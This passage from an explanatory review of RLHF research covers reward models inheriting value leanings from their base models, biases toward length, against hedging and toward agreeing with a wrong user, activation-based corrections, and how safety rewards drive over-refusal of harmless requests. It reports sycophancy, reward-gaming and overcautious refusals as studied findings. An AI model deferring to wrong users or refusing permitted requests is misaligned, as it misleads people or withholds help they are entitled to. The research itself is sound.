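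| | Gemma-based, 2 billion parameters | Llama-based, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench score | 88.4 | 90.9 |
| Highest-scoring answers | love (4.59), felicity (4.47), sonder (4.22), wonder (4.19), hope (4.16) | freedom (3.36), love (3.25), life (3.20), connection (2.97), imagination (2.84) |
| Lowest-scoring answers | mostly slurs and words for violence | mostly fragments of code, but also "homosexuals" and "jihadists" |

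Both reward models score "love" highly, but "freedom" ranks first for the Llama-based model and is not among the Gemma-based model's top 22 tokens.

Christian and colleagues say the two reward models were trained on the same preference data, but this may be only partly true. The developer trained each model in two stages. According to their Hugging Face pages, the first stage used preference_dataset_mixture2_and_safe_pku for the Gemma-based model and preference_700K for the Llama-based model. The second stage used Skywork preference data for both. The two first-stage datasets may overlap, but comparing these two models alone can't show that the base model caused the contrast between them.

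The researchers calculated how similar the token rankings were for each pair of the ten reward models and tested whether pairs with the same base model were more alike. According to the 2026 paper, sharing a base model explained 27% of the variance. This figure comes from only 45 pairs, and it includes the effect of anything else that reward models with the same base have in common. When the 2025 analysis also included the reward models' positions on RewardBench, those positions explained most of the similarity, with a coefficient of 0.69 compared with 0.05 for the base model. The two factors are hard to separate in this sample because three of the four Gemma-based models ranked 2nd, 3rd and 5th, while all six Llama-based ones ranked between 10th and 20th.

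Christian and colleagues also compared the reward models' rankings with those of 12,515 volunteers on EloEverything, a website where people chose which of two Wikipedia topics they ranked higher. Judging by the average rank correlations, two reward models put a random pair of topics in the same order about 78% of the time, while a reward model and the volunteers agreed about 65% of the time. Five of the ten reward models put "Unconditional love" first. One of the Llama-based models put "Sports bra" first. ArmoRM, which Razin and colleagues used as the true reward in their training experiments, put "Gödel, Escher, Bach" first.

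Some of the disagreements between the reward models and people are more worrying. The volunteers ranked "Black people" about 200th of more than 7,000 topics, while the reward models ranked it about 6,600th on average. The researchers suspect that data meant to teach harmlessness caused this gap, because the names of such groups appear there mostly in rejected answers. The volunteers weren't a representative sample, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

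### Agency and communion

In the 2026 study, the team used word lists from psychology instead of informally comparing top words. Psychologists use "agency" for concerns about achieving individual goals and "communion" for concerns about forming and keeping relationships, together called the Big Two. An existing dictionary lists words and stems for each. Agency words include "success", "skills" and "capability", and communion words include "love", "friends" and "relationships". The researchers expanded the stems by hand, because automatic expansion produced false matches such as "winter" for the stem "win".

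They also increased the number of prompts from three to 54. Half ask for the best thing and half for the worst, with small changes of wording, such as "greatest" instead of "most good" or "ever" instead of "of all time". The negative prompts help check whether a reward model gives high scores to certain words whatever the question, because those words would then rank highly as both the best and the worst thing.

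The Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models differed on the Big Two, agency and communion. For the positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the negative prompts.

The differences had a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) of 0.40 to 0.43. If the values follow a normal distribution, a d of 0.4 means that a random value from the higher group is above a random value from the lower group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Christian and colleagues call this a medium effect, though the two families still overlap a good deal.

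The difference is clearer among the highest-scoring answers, which matter most when a policy is under strong pressure to raise its reward. The Gemma-based models' top ten tokens included an average of five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models' top ten included an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. The Llama-based models therefore favour agency only relative to the Gemma-based ones, since their top tokens still included more communion words than agency words.

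The team ran the same test with a second dictionary, which covers five moral concerns. For the positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the result for care reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher under both kinds of prompt, so those results may reflect a preference for certain words more than a judgement about values.

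### Tracing the difference to the base models

If the reward models inherited this difference, the language models they started from should show it too. Christian and colleagues gave the 54 prompts to the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They recorded the log-probability of each of 82 nouns from the Big Two lists, which is the logarithm of the chance that the model gives that noun as its answer. Llama ranked agency nouns higher and Gemma ranked communion nouns higher. The pattern again reversed when the prompts asked for the worst thing. The pretrained versions showed the same pattern, so at least part of the difference was present before Meta and Google began instruction tuning.

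The 2025 paper reports another sign that reward models inherit traits from the language models they are built on. When the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, eight of the ten reward models gave higher scores to more common words, even when the analysis accounted for how positive or negative each word was. A language model learns how common each word is during pretraining, but a reward model has no obvious reason to score common words more highly.

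The team then found a way to treat the difference between two language models as a reward model in its own right. They started from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for the reward r gives

r(x, y) = β · log(policy(y|x) / base(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect how the answers rank. The calculation works for any two language models that give every answer some probability, even if neither was trained from the other. With Gemma as the base and Llama as the policy, r is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama, which researchers call an implicit reward.

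Used directly, the log-ratio gives absurd results for tokens that neither model would ever write. Suppose that Gemma answers "Freedom" with probability 0.1 and Llama with probability 0.4. The log-ratio is log 4, or about 1.39. Now suppose that a stray piece of code has a probability of one in a trillion for Gemma and one in a billion for Llama. Its log-ratio is log 1000, or about 6.91, which would put it far above "Freedom" in the ranking. The team therefore weighted the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

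score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

where p is the answer's probability for Gemma and q is its probability for Llama. With this mixture weighting, "Freedom" scores about 0.35 in the example and the piece of code scores almost exactly zero.

To check that the score detects real changes in values, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" or "hierarchy", and compared it with the original. When they used the chat format from the fine-tuning, those ten words were the ten highest ranked.

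Of the 85,517 tokens that Gemma and Llama share, "Freedom" had the highest score for the change from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B on the "greatest thing ever" prompt. Only the pair of asterisks that marks bold text scored lower than "Love". The method doesn't single out words about values, so this result suggests that the difference between agency and communion is one of the largest between the two models' answers to this prompt.

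The difference extended beyond these two small models. The team compared three Gemma 2 models with seven Llama 3 models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings. The gap grew with the size of the Gemma model and, with one exception, the size of the Llama model.

### Training reward models on identical data

A difference between two language models could still disappear when developers turn them into reward models. To test this, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They trained both on the same preference data, with the Bradley-Terry loss and the same training settings.

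One Gemma-Llama pair was trained on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork collection. Other pairs were trained on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another collection, Unified Feedback. The team saved a copy of each reward model every 1,000 training steps and ran exhaustive token search on the copies.

In the Skywork pair, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four saved copies, then levelled off, and it remained when training ended after 9,578 steps. The two reward models moved towards each other. "Choice" rose in the Gemma-based model's ranking, while "neighbors" and "volunteers" fell. "Families" and "marriages" rose in the Llama-based model's ranking, and "accuracy" fell.

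Underspecification may explain why the gap didn't close. People who compare chatbot answers seldom have to choose between love and freedom, so a reward model can fit their choices well and still keep most of its original ordering of such words.

The gap was smaller when the reward models were trained on larger datasets, and it made little difference which collection the data came from. The team concluded that mitigating the gap takes about 100,000 comparisons or more. This figure is rough because only one of the dataset sizes they tested was above 100,000. Every reward model also went through its data twice, so those with more data trained for longer, and the experiment can't separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more training.

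Further results suggest that 100,000 comparisons won't always be enough. When the team repeated the experiment with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the resulting reward models leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based ones. With the Skywork data, the Qwen-based model's lean didn't shrink during training and may have grown, and its gap with the Llama-based model remained even at the largest dataset size.

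The other result comes from published Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models by the developer of the "love" and "freedom" pair. The gap between them was still large after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. However, the developer used a method that preserves the model's ability to write text while it learns to score answers, and Christian and colleagues note that this may also preserve more of the base model's values. The first-stage data apparently differed too, so this is not a clean test of how much data it takes to remove the gap.

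The controlled runs are the best evidence that the choice of base model changes a reward model's scores. In the experiment with 25 T5 reward models, the pretraining seed affected which answers a reward model picked, but nobody could predict the effect of a particular seed. In the controlled runs, the effect has a consistent direction across several versions and sizes of Llama and Gemma, so a developer could take it into account before choosing a base model.

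The runs don't show which differences between Gemma and Llama affect the reward models, because the two differ in pretraining data, instruction tuning, vocabulary and size. The team also used low-rank adaptation, which saves compute by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small set of added ones. Fine-tuning all the parameters might remove more of the difference that the reward models inherit from Gemma and Llama.

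### From one-word answers to trained models

People rarely want one-word answers from a chatbot, and a reward model's score for "Freedom" may be a poor guide to how it would score two long replies to someone deciding whether to give up a job to care for a parent. Christian and colleagues reply that short answers make a complete search possible and that the results held up when they increased the number of prompts from three to 54. But the 54 prompts are all rewordings of two questions, so they show little more than that the result doesn't depend on the exact phrasing.

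The researchers also point to the longer answers in the 2025 paper. That paper's search algorithm starts with a string of tokens and repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the reward. For the prompt about the greatest thing, the high-scoring results included "LOVE" and "LIFE" surrounded by asterisks. Without the request for one word, the search produced ungrammatical strings, one of which praised "authentic Love". These results fit the Gemma-based model's one-word ranking. However, the paper names only the small Gemma-based reward model for these searches, so they can't show that the difference between Gemma and Llama carries over to longer answers. A trained policy would also be unlikely to write such strings.

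The reward models that the team trained were small, with 2 or 3 billion parameters, so the result might not hold for larger ones. The team responds that the public reward models had up to 27 billion parameters, and that the implicit reward comparisons went up to 70 billion and showed a growing gap. Both points make it more likely that large reward models inherit values too. But the public reward models didn't all have the same training data, and the implicit rewards came from language models that hadn't been trained on the preference data. Neither paper includes large reward models trained from different bases on identical data.

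The most important gap in the evidence is that it includes no policy trained with these reward models. Christian and colleagues write that the bias leads to meaningful differences in language models' behaviour, but they infer this from the reward models' highest-scoring tokens. The 2025 paper is more cautious and says it is unclear how a reward model's biases interact with the policy's base model and the KL penalty.

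The scores in the table above give a rough idea of what training might do. The Llama-based model scores "freedom" only 0.11 points above "LOVE". In the ideal case with β = 1, training on it would multiply the odds of "freedom" over "LOVE" by e^0.11, or about 1.12, which users would hardly notice. The Gemma-based model scores "LOVE" at least 0.73 points above "freedom", so training on it would at least double the odds in favour of "LOVE". A weaker KL penalty would magnify both effects. These estimates cover only two single-word answers to one prompt.

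The result would also depend on the model the policy starts from. Malik and colleagues advise developers to build the reward model from the same family as the policy. If Gemma's lean towards communion carries over to ordinary conversations, a Gemma policy trained this way would get it from both its own starting probabilities and the reward. The KL penalty wouldn't correct the lean, because it keeps the policy close to a starting model that already has it. Christian and colleagues similarly point out that remedies that change only the penalty leave the bias in the reward.

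## Five reward models compared on length, hedging and agreement with the user

Most of the evidence that Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models differ comes from one-word answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) compared five public reward models on full sentences and worked solutions. They tested whether the scores depend on an answer's length, how sure it sounds and whether it agrees with the user. They didn't train any policies, so apart from one test with best-of-N sampling, their results show only how the reward models score answers.

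Skywork made three of the five reward models by putting Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and two sizes of Qwen3 (8 billion and 0.6 billion) through the same training pipeline. The fourth is a Llama-based model from the non-profit research institute Ai2. Malik and colleagues released it with REWARDBENCH 2. The fifth is much older and weaker. The OpenAssistant project built it in 2023 on DeBERTa, a small language model from Microsoft.

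| Reward model | REWARDBENCH 2 accuracy | Prefers correct answer, concise | Prefers correct answer, verbose | Accuracy lost to hedging | Sides with a wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89.4% | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 85.4% | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
| Ai2-Llama-8B | 79.8% | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 69.8% | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
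| DeBERTa | 26.4% | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |

Fein and colleagues measured the benchmark accuracies themselves, so these figures aren't comparable with the official overall scores quoted earlier. DeBERTa scores barely above the 25% that guessing would give.

Skywork-Llama-8B scores highest on the benchmark, but it has the second-largest hedging penalty of the five models, and three of the others were better at telling correct maths solutions from incorrect ones of similar length. The Ai2 model scores ten points higher on the benchmark than the smallest Skywork model, but it more often favours answers that agree with a user who is wrong.

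### Length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), an early study of length bias, used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preference data. On WebGPT, a set of questions with long answers rated by people, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. The researchers compared the rewards of answers of similar length from before and after training. Only 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% and 53% on the other two datasets.

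They also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by how close they came to a target length. On WebGPT, the policy trained this way beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, while the policy trained with the real reward model beat it in 58%. AI judges made these comparisons, and they may also favor long answers.

The longer answer was preferred in only 56% of the WebGPT pairs. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the data to remove this slight preference for length, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. Much of what the reward model had learned was apparently to favor longer answers. On a set of conversations, balancing the data hardly weakened the link between length and reward.

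Developers have since curated their preference data to remove the length bias. To test how well this worked, Fein and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of maths word problems for schoolchildren. A Llama model attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers selected one correct solution and one incorrect one. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one as often after the expansion as before it.

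DeBERTa chose the correct solution 49.5% of the time when that solution was concise and 83.7% when it was verbose. It couldn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones on these problems and scored the longer text higher. The four newer models favored shorter text. When the correct solution was verbose, Skywork-Qwen-8B's accuracy fell from 84.9% to 71.0%, and the Ai2 model's fell from 81.2% to 56.2%, which is not much better than chance.

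Some penalty for padding is reasonable, since few people want 477 words on a school maths problem. But a correct solution is still more useful than a wrong one, even if it's long-winded. Fein and colleagues ask only that length not lead the reward model to prefer a wrong answer, so the reward can still depend on length.

The direction of the bias also depends on the prompts. Across the answers in REWARDBENCH 2, all five reward models gave higher scores to longer answers, with rank correlations from 0.27 for Skywork-Llama-8B to 0.61 for DeBERTa. Part of this may be legitimate, because a longer answer often contains more information. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests, the researchers compared answers to the same request. The Skywork models and DeBERTa scored longer answers higher, and the Ai2 model scored shorter ones slightly higher, though all these correlations were below 0.2. So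 a developer can't assume that correcting a reward model's training data for length has removed the bias, or predict whether the model will favour longer or shorter answers without testing it on prompts like their own.

### Hedging

Earlier work found that reward models penalise expressions of doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports average scores from one reward model of 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for statements with emphatic markers of certainty, and −1.86 for hedged ones. Human annotators also disfavoured hedging, so the reward model may have learned this penalty from them. The annotators had no matching preference for emphatic certainty. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models give higher scores to answers with high stated confidence, whatever their quality, and that RLHF tends to make language models overstate their confidence.

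Fein and colleagues took questions with known answers from four collections, covering maths, general knowledge, academic subjects and a mix of reasoning tasks. They compared a direct answer with the same answer after the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They argue that a reward model capable of the task should score the four possible combinations in this order:

r(correct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong)

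Hedging should slightly lower a correct answer's score and raise a wrong answer's score, but never put a correct answer below a wrong one. But hedging only the correct answer cut accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy fell from about 73% to 46%, so it scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged correct one more often than not. DeBERTa's accuracy fell the least, mainly because it started close to 50%.

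The penalty for hedging varied with the subject. On maths questions, the Ai2 model preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer to the blunt version only 6% of the time. On PlausibleQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with believable wrong options, it did so 63% of the time. The same reward model would therefore give a maths tutor and a trivia assistant quite different incentives to hedge.

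Fein and colleagues also attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to the correct answer and checked which label each reward model scored highest. Ideally, a reward model would favour the "high" label on questions where it had ranked the correct answer first, and a lower label on the others. The correlation between the favoured label and the reward model's own accuracy was 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, 0.27 for the Ai2 model, 0.18 for Skywork-Qwen-8B and close to zero for the other two. Skywork-Llama-8B did best on this test even though it heavily penalised answers that began with an admission of doubt.

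### Agreement with the user

In the third test, the user's message included a suggestion such as "I think the answer is 12". Fein and colleagues kept only the questions on which a reward model had given the correct option the highest score without the suggestion. If the model then favored a user's wrong answer, uncertainty about the correct one can't explain it.

When the user was wrong, Skywork-Qwen-8B favored agreement 24% of the time, Skywork-Llama-8B 31%, the Ai2 model 58% and DeBERTa 63%. When the user was right, the Ai2 model favored agreement 99.6% of the time, Skywork-Qwen-8B 96% and DeBERTa only 60%. DeBERTa's rate was about the same in both cases, so its scores look more unstable than deferential. The Ai2 model is a clearer case of deference.

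Deference can help when the user knows better. Fein and colleagues also looked at questions that the reward models had answered wrongly without help. On maths, a correct suggestion from the user moved the Ai2 model to the right answer 96% of the time, compared with 50% for Skywork-Llama-8B. But a wrong suggestion moved the Ai2 model away from a right answer 76% of the time, compared with 51% for Skywork-Llama-8B. The better choice depends partly on how often the chatbot's users are right, which benchmark accuracy doesn't measure.

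The Ai2 and Skywork-Llama models both build on Llama 3.1 8B, yet their rates of siding with a wrong user differ by 27 points. The two larger Skywork models build on different model families, and their rates differ by only 7 points. Unlike the preference for words about freedom or love, this trait seems to have depended more on the preference data and training method than on the base model, though three reward models are too few to settle the question.

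The test covers a narrow kind of sycophancy. Each question has a correct answer, and the user gives an opinion about it in one sentence. A reward model could do well on this test and still give high scores to responses that flatter a user's poetry or business plan.

### The writing style of other language models

Reward models may also favour text that resembles the output of a particular language model, perhaps because that model wrote many of the preferred answers in their training data. To measure this, Fein and colleagues took 4,800 answers to real users' prompts and calculated how probable each answer was under ten language models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. An answer's resemblance to the style of model m is

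log P_m(answer) / bytes − median of the same quantity for the other nine models

where "bytes" is the length of the answer. Subtracting the median matters because common phrasing is probable under every language model.

The correlations between this measure and the rewards were weak, averaging about 0.1 in size for each reward model, or roughly 1% of the variation in how the answers ranked. But all five reward models gave higher scores to answers that resembled the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. For the style of the small Llama 2 chat model, the correlation was 0.16 with DeBERTa's scores and −0.21 with Skywork-Llama-8B's.

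Fein and colleagues suggest that this sensitivity might partly explain why reward models work better in training when they share a lineage with the policy. Their figures give the idea little support, because Skywork-Qwen-8B's scores correlated less with the style of its own base model, Qwen3-8B (0.06), than with the style of Llama 3.1 8B (0.17). The measure also can't fully separate style from quality, since a capable language model may assign higher probability to better answers.

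### Removing a bias from the activations

Just before a reward model produces its score, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers, the activation h. Researchers have found that a simple feature of a text often corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Fein and colleagues tried to correct each bias by finding its direction and removing it from h, which requires no retraining.

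They first collect pairs of answers that differ in the feature, such as hedged and direct versions of the same sentence. They average the activations of each group, subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length one. This gives the direction p. For every new answer, they then replace h with

h_new = h − α (p · h) p

where p · h measures how far the activation extends along p, and α sets the strength of the correction. With α = 1, nothing is left along that direction. If h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), for example, h_new is (0, 4).

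The last layer of a typical reward model is linear, so that r = w · h for some fixed list of weights w. Substituting h_new gives a new reward of

r − α (p · h)(w · p)

The correction therefore subtracts an amount proportional to how strongly the answer shows the feature. It can fix a bonus or penalty that works the same way for every answer, but not one that should depend on the circumstances.

The correction worked well for length. The Ai2 model's accuracy with verbose correct solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, and Skywork-Qwen-8B's from 71.0% to 81.4%. DeBERTa's fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, as it should for a reward model that can't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Skywork-Llama-8B's two-point gain was not statistically significant. The correction for hedging brought every model's penalty to within four points of zero. A similar correction reduced a bias towards options in certain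 positions in a list, though less reliably.

The hedging correction cut Skywork-Llama-8B's hedging penalty from 27.1 points to 0.8, while its accuracy on REWARDBENCH 2 barely changed, from 89.4% to 89.3%. A developer comparing the two versions by benchmark accuracy couldn't tell that one penalizes hedging far more than the other.

The correction had side effects. On maths questions it could answer, Skywork-Llama-8B had always scored the direct correct answer above the hedged one. After the correction it did so only 60% of the time, which some developers would consider too tolerant of needless hedging. The correction can also shrink the differences between scores. In one Skywork model, the average gap between good and bad answers on the benchmark fell from 20.2 to 5.2. With an unchanged KL penalty, that would weaken the reward's effect on the policy about as much as raising β fourfold.

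For the best-of-N test, a small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model picked one answer before the length correction and one after it. On AlpacaEval, the average absolute correlation between length and reward among answers to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. An AI judge, with an adjustment for length, narrowly preferred the corrected choices for four of the five reward models, with win rates of 51% to 54%. For the Ai2 model, the corrected choices won 46% of the time.

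On GSM8K, the average accuracy of the chosen solutions rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Almost all of the gain came from DeBERTa, which went from 32.8% to 36.4%, while none of the newer models changed by more than 0.2 points. Removing the length bias from a modern reward model made little difference to which maths solutions it selected, even though the bias had been large in the test with rewritten answers. The 64 samples probably included few pairs as uneven in length as a 477-word correct solution and a 184-word wrong one.

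The method failed for sycophancy. On a mixed set of reasoning tasks, it reduced how often Skywork-Qwen-8B sided with a wrong user from 37% to 16%. But correct suggestions also helped less often, on 17% of the questions that the reward model had answered wrongly by itself, down from 57%. On maths, the method made the Ai2 model side with a wrong user more often (89%, up from 76%) and benefit from a correct suggestion less often (28%, down from 96%).

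This is partly because the correction formula subtracts the same amount for the same degree of agreement whether the user is right or wrong, while a good reward model should favour agreement when the user is right and disfavour it when the user is wrong. Fein and colleagues also trained a simple linear classifier to distinguish the two kinds of agreement from the activations. It scored between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For length, the same kind of classifier scored above 0.99 on all four newer models.

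Fine-tuning is another option. *RewardExplainer* (2026) found that a Mistral-based reward model was biased towards redundant elaboration, polished or prestigious language, and uncertainty expressed in numbers. The paper reports improvements after fine-tuning several reward models on data designed to counter such biases, even for a Skywork model from the same series as the three above.

### Adding a length penalty during training

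Some of the same researchers later trained policies. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, used Skywork-Llama-8B to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt. They subtracted a length penalty from the reward:

reward = reward model's score − λ · (number of tokens) / 100

They trained four policies at each of three values of λ. The table shows the averages, including accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model has to supply the answer itself, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

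| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

Skywork-Llama-8B gives hedged answers much lower scores, but training on it without a length penalty didn't change the policy's stated confidence or its accuracy. The policy stated its confidence as a percentage, which isn't the same as hedging in words. Training also lasted only 600 steps, and a longer run might have had more effect.

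With the strongest length penalty, the answers became shorter as intended, but the policy also became more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the penalty made training favor confidence instead of length, because hedging takes up words and the reward model already scores confident answers higher. They didn't test this mechanism directly, or check whether the policy had begun to decline more questions, which could also lower its accuracy. The size of the drop is also uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the final accuracy runs from 29% to 52%.

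They also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a correction that works from one that moves the problem to another trait, because the outcome also depends on the policy's starting distribution. They propose running the corrected reward model in best-of-N or a short training run, with at least two different starting policies, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy together. None of the 30 published works they surveyed on correcting reward biases reported enough to rule out such a shift.

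## Refusals under different safety rewards

The reward used in training can change how often a chatbot refuses. The clearest evidence comes from *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), in which Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models with different safety rewards and counted how often each one refused harmless requests. Unlike most of the results on length, hedging and agreement, this evidence comes from training language models.

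### Building a reward from rules

OpenAI trained a reward model only on judgements of helpfulness. The preference data contained no unsafe requests, and when a request called for a refusal, the model's scores didn't distinguish a good refusal from a rude one or from a harmful answer.

Developers usually have annotators rate answers to unsafe requests, but Mu and colleagues wrote rules instead. They started from a policy that sorts requests into categories and sets an ideal type of response for each. The policy calls for a short refusal to a request for malware, a sympathetic refusal to a message about suicide, and compliance with a request to translate or classify offensive text.

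They then broke these ideals down into propositions, which are statements that are either true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language". Rules say which combinations of propositions are ideal, tolerable or unacceptable for each type of response. A language model acting as the grader reads each answer and estimates the probability that each proposition is true. The total reward is

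R(x, y) = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

where most of the φ's are the grader's probabilities for single propositions, a few are probabilities for whole classes such as "ideal", and the w's are weights. To set the weights, the team generated four answers of differing quality to each of about 6,700 prompts and minimised

loss = max(0, 1 + R(worse answer) − R(better answer))

The loss reaches zero when the better answer scores at least one point higher than the worse one. For example, if the helpfulness model gives a harmful answer 3 and a refusal 1, the rules have to add at least three more points to the refusal than to the harmful answer. The only human labels in this process were for 518 conversations, and the researchers used them to tune the grader's instructions.

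### Refusals after training with each reward

The main comparison covers three policies of roughly GPT-4's size. The first learned from the helpfulness reward alone, the second from a reward model whose data also included safety ratings by experienced annotators, and the third from the helpfulness reward plus the rules. Researchers on the team judged the answers to 283 requests that deserved help and 70 that deserved a refusal, without seeing which policy had written each answer.

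| Reward | Answers with no disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness and human safety data | 100% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness and rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Training on human safety data removed all the disallowed content but raised over-refusals from 1.9% to 15.3%. For example, the policy refused a harmless request for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball. With the rules, over-refusals rose only to 3.0%, but 2.7% of answers still contained disallowed content. A developer who cares most about preventing harm could reasonably prefer the policy trained on human data.

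The same policy refused only 4.5% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a public test of questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. XSTest prompts made up most of the harmless requests in the human evaluation, so the higher refusal rate in that evaluation probably came largely from real users' messages that a moderation model had flagged. Testing on XSTest alone would have underestimated how often the policy refused harmless requests.

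The policy trained on an earlier version of the human-data reward model refused every harmless request in the evaluation set, which also gave it a perfect safety score. Mu and colleagues traced this to the preference data. Only a third of the harmless prompts came with a refusal marked as a bad answer, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. As a result, the reward model gave refusals of harmless requests almost the same average score as helpful answers. The team fixed this by adding bad refusals from a list of about 50. The safety data determined whether the chatbot answered harmless requests at all, even though it made up only 1% of the reward model's training data.

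Annotators' habits can also affect the reward in unintended ways. In one experiment, some annotators favoured replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't help users in other countries.

The three policies in the table differ in their earlier fine-tuning examples as well as their rewards, and the helpfulness-only policy was given no safety prompts during PPO. The pairs of smaller policies below allow a cleaner comparison, because the policies in each pair were trained with the same fine-tuning data and prompts and differ only in the reward.

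| Reward (smaller policies) | Refusals in the ideal style | Answers with no disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0% | 89.2% | 95.6% |
| Helpfulness and rules | 76.7% | 94.5% | 93.7% |
| Human safety data | 93.8% | 99.3% | 75.3% |
| Human safety data and rules | 83.5% | 96.2% | 91.7% |

(The paper's appendix appears to swap the headings of the last two columns for these policies, so the table follows the main text.)

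Adding the rules to the human-data reward cut over-refusals from 24.7% to 8.3%, but the policy let through slightly more disallowed content. Adding them to the helpfulness reward made the policy safer, but it refused slightly more. The rules therefore moved both policies towards the behaviour that OpenAI had specified.

An automated grader produced these figures using the same propositions as the reward, which could make the policies trained on the rules look better than they are. This is less of a concern for over-refusals, because the grader correctly judged whether an answer stated an inability to comply about 98% of the time.

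How cautious the policy becomes depends on the weights given to the rules as well as the rules themselves. Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand, from +1 for an ideal answer to −1 for one with disallowed content, and then multiplied those weights by ten. With the fitted weights, the policy over-refused 6.3% of the time and wrote disallowed content 5.5% of the time. With the hand-set weights, these rates were 9.7% and 3.8%, and with the weights multiplied by ten, they were 12.3% and 1.4%. Policies trained with smaller graders also over-refused more.

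### Later rewards for safe and helpful answers

A reward that only penalises harm encourages a model to refuse, because a refusal is almost never harmful. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes training Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with a safety classifier as the only reward. The model became almost perfectly safe by refusing extremely often. A hybrid reward that also penalised refusals raised the share of safe answers from about 60% to over 97% without making the model refuse so often. The model trained with only the classifier lost little on tests of mathematics, coding and science, so a developer who checked only those results could have missed the change in refusals.

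OpenAI has since moved away from rewarding correct refusals. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the reward that it used for GPT-5:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. The helpfulness score includes useful alternatives and clear explanations of a refusal, so a policy can earn some reward even when it can't give the user what they asked for.

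Suppose a user asks which methods car thieves use. A detailed guide might score 1 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, a general overview 0.7 and 1, and a bare refusal 0.1 and 1. Multiplying the two scores gives rewards of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.1, so training favours the overview. If a more lenient safety grader gave the guide 0.8, training would favour the guide instead. Multiplication makes partial answers worthwhile, but the developer's safety policy still determines how much detail the model learns to give. OpenAI changed that policy at the same time, from refusing requests for advice on wrongdoing to considering whether an answer would make harm materially easier.

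To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training, which taught one to refuse and the other to give the most helpful safe answer. They compared the two on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The second model was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, about as safe on openly malicious ones, and more helpful when its answers were safe. Its mistakes were also less severe. The two models were trained on different example answers before reinforcement learning, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

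When a model reasons before answering, developers must also decide which part of its output to reward. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) argue that safety-trained models often refuse without using their reasoning to consider whether a request has an innocent meaning. On harmful prompts, they reward a model for exploring the harmful interpretation in its reasoning and separately for giving a safe final answer. On harmless prompts, they reward helpfulness, as scored by a Skywork reward model and an AI judge.

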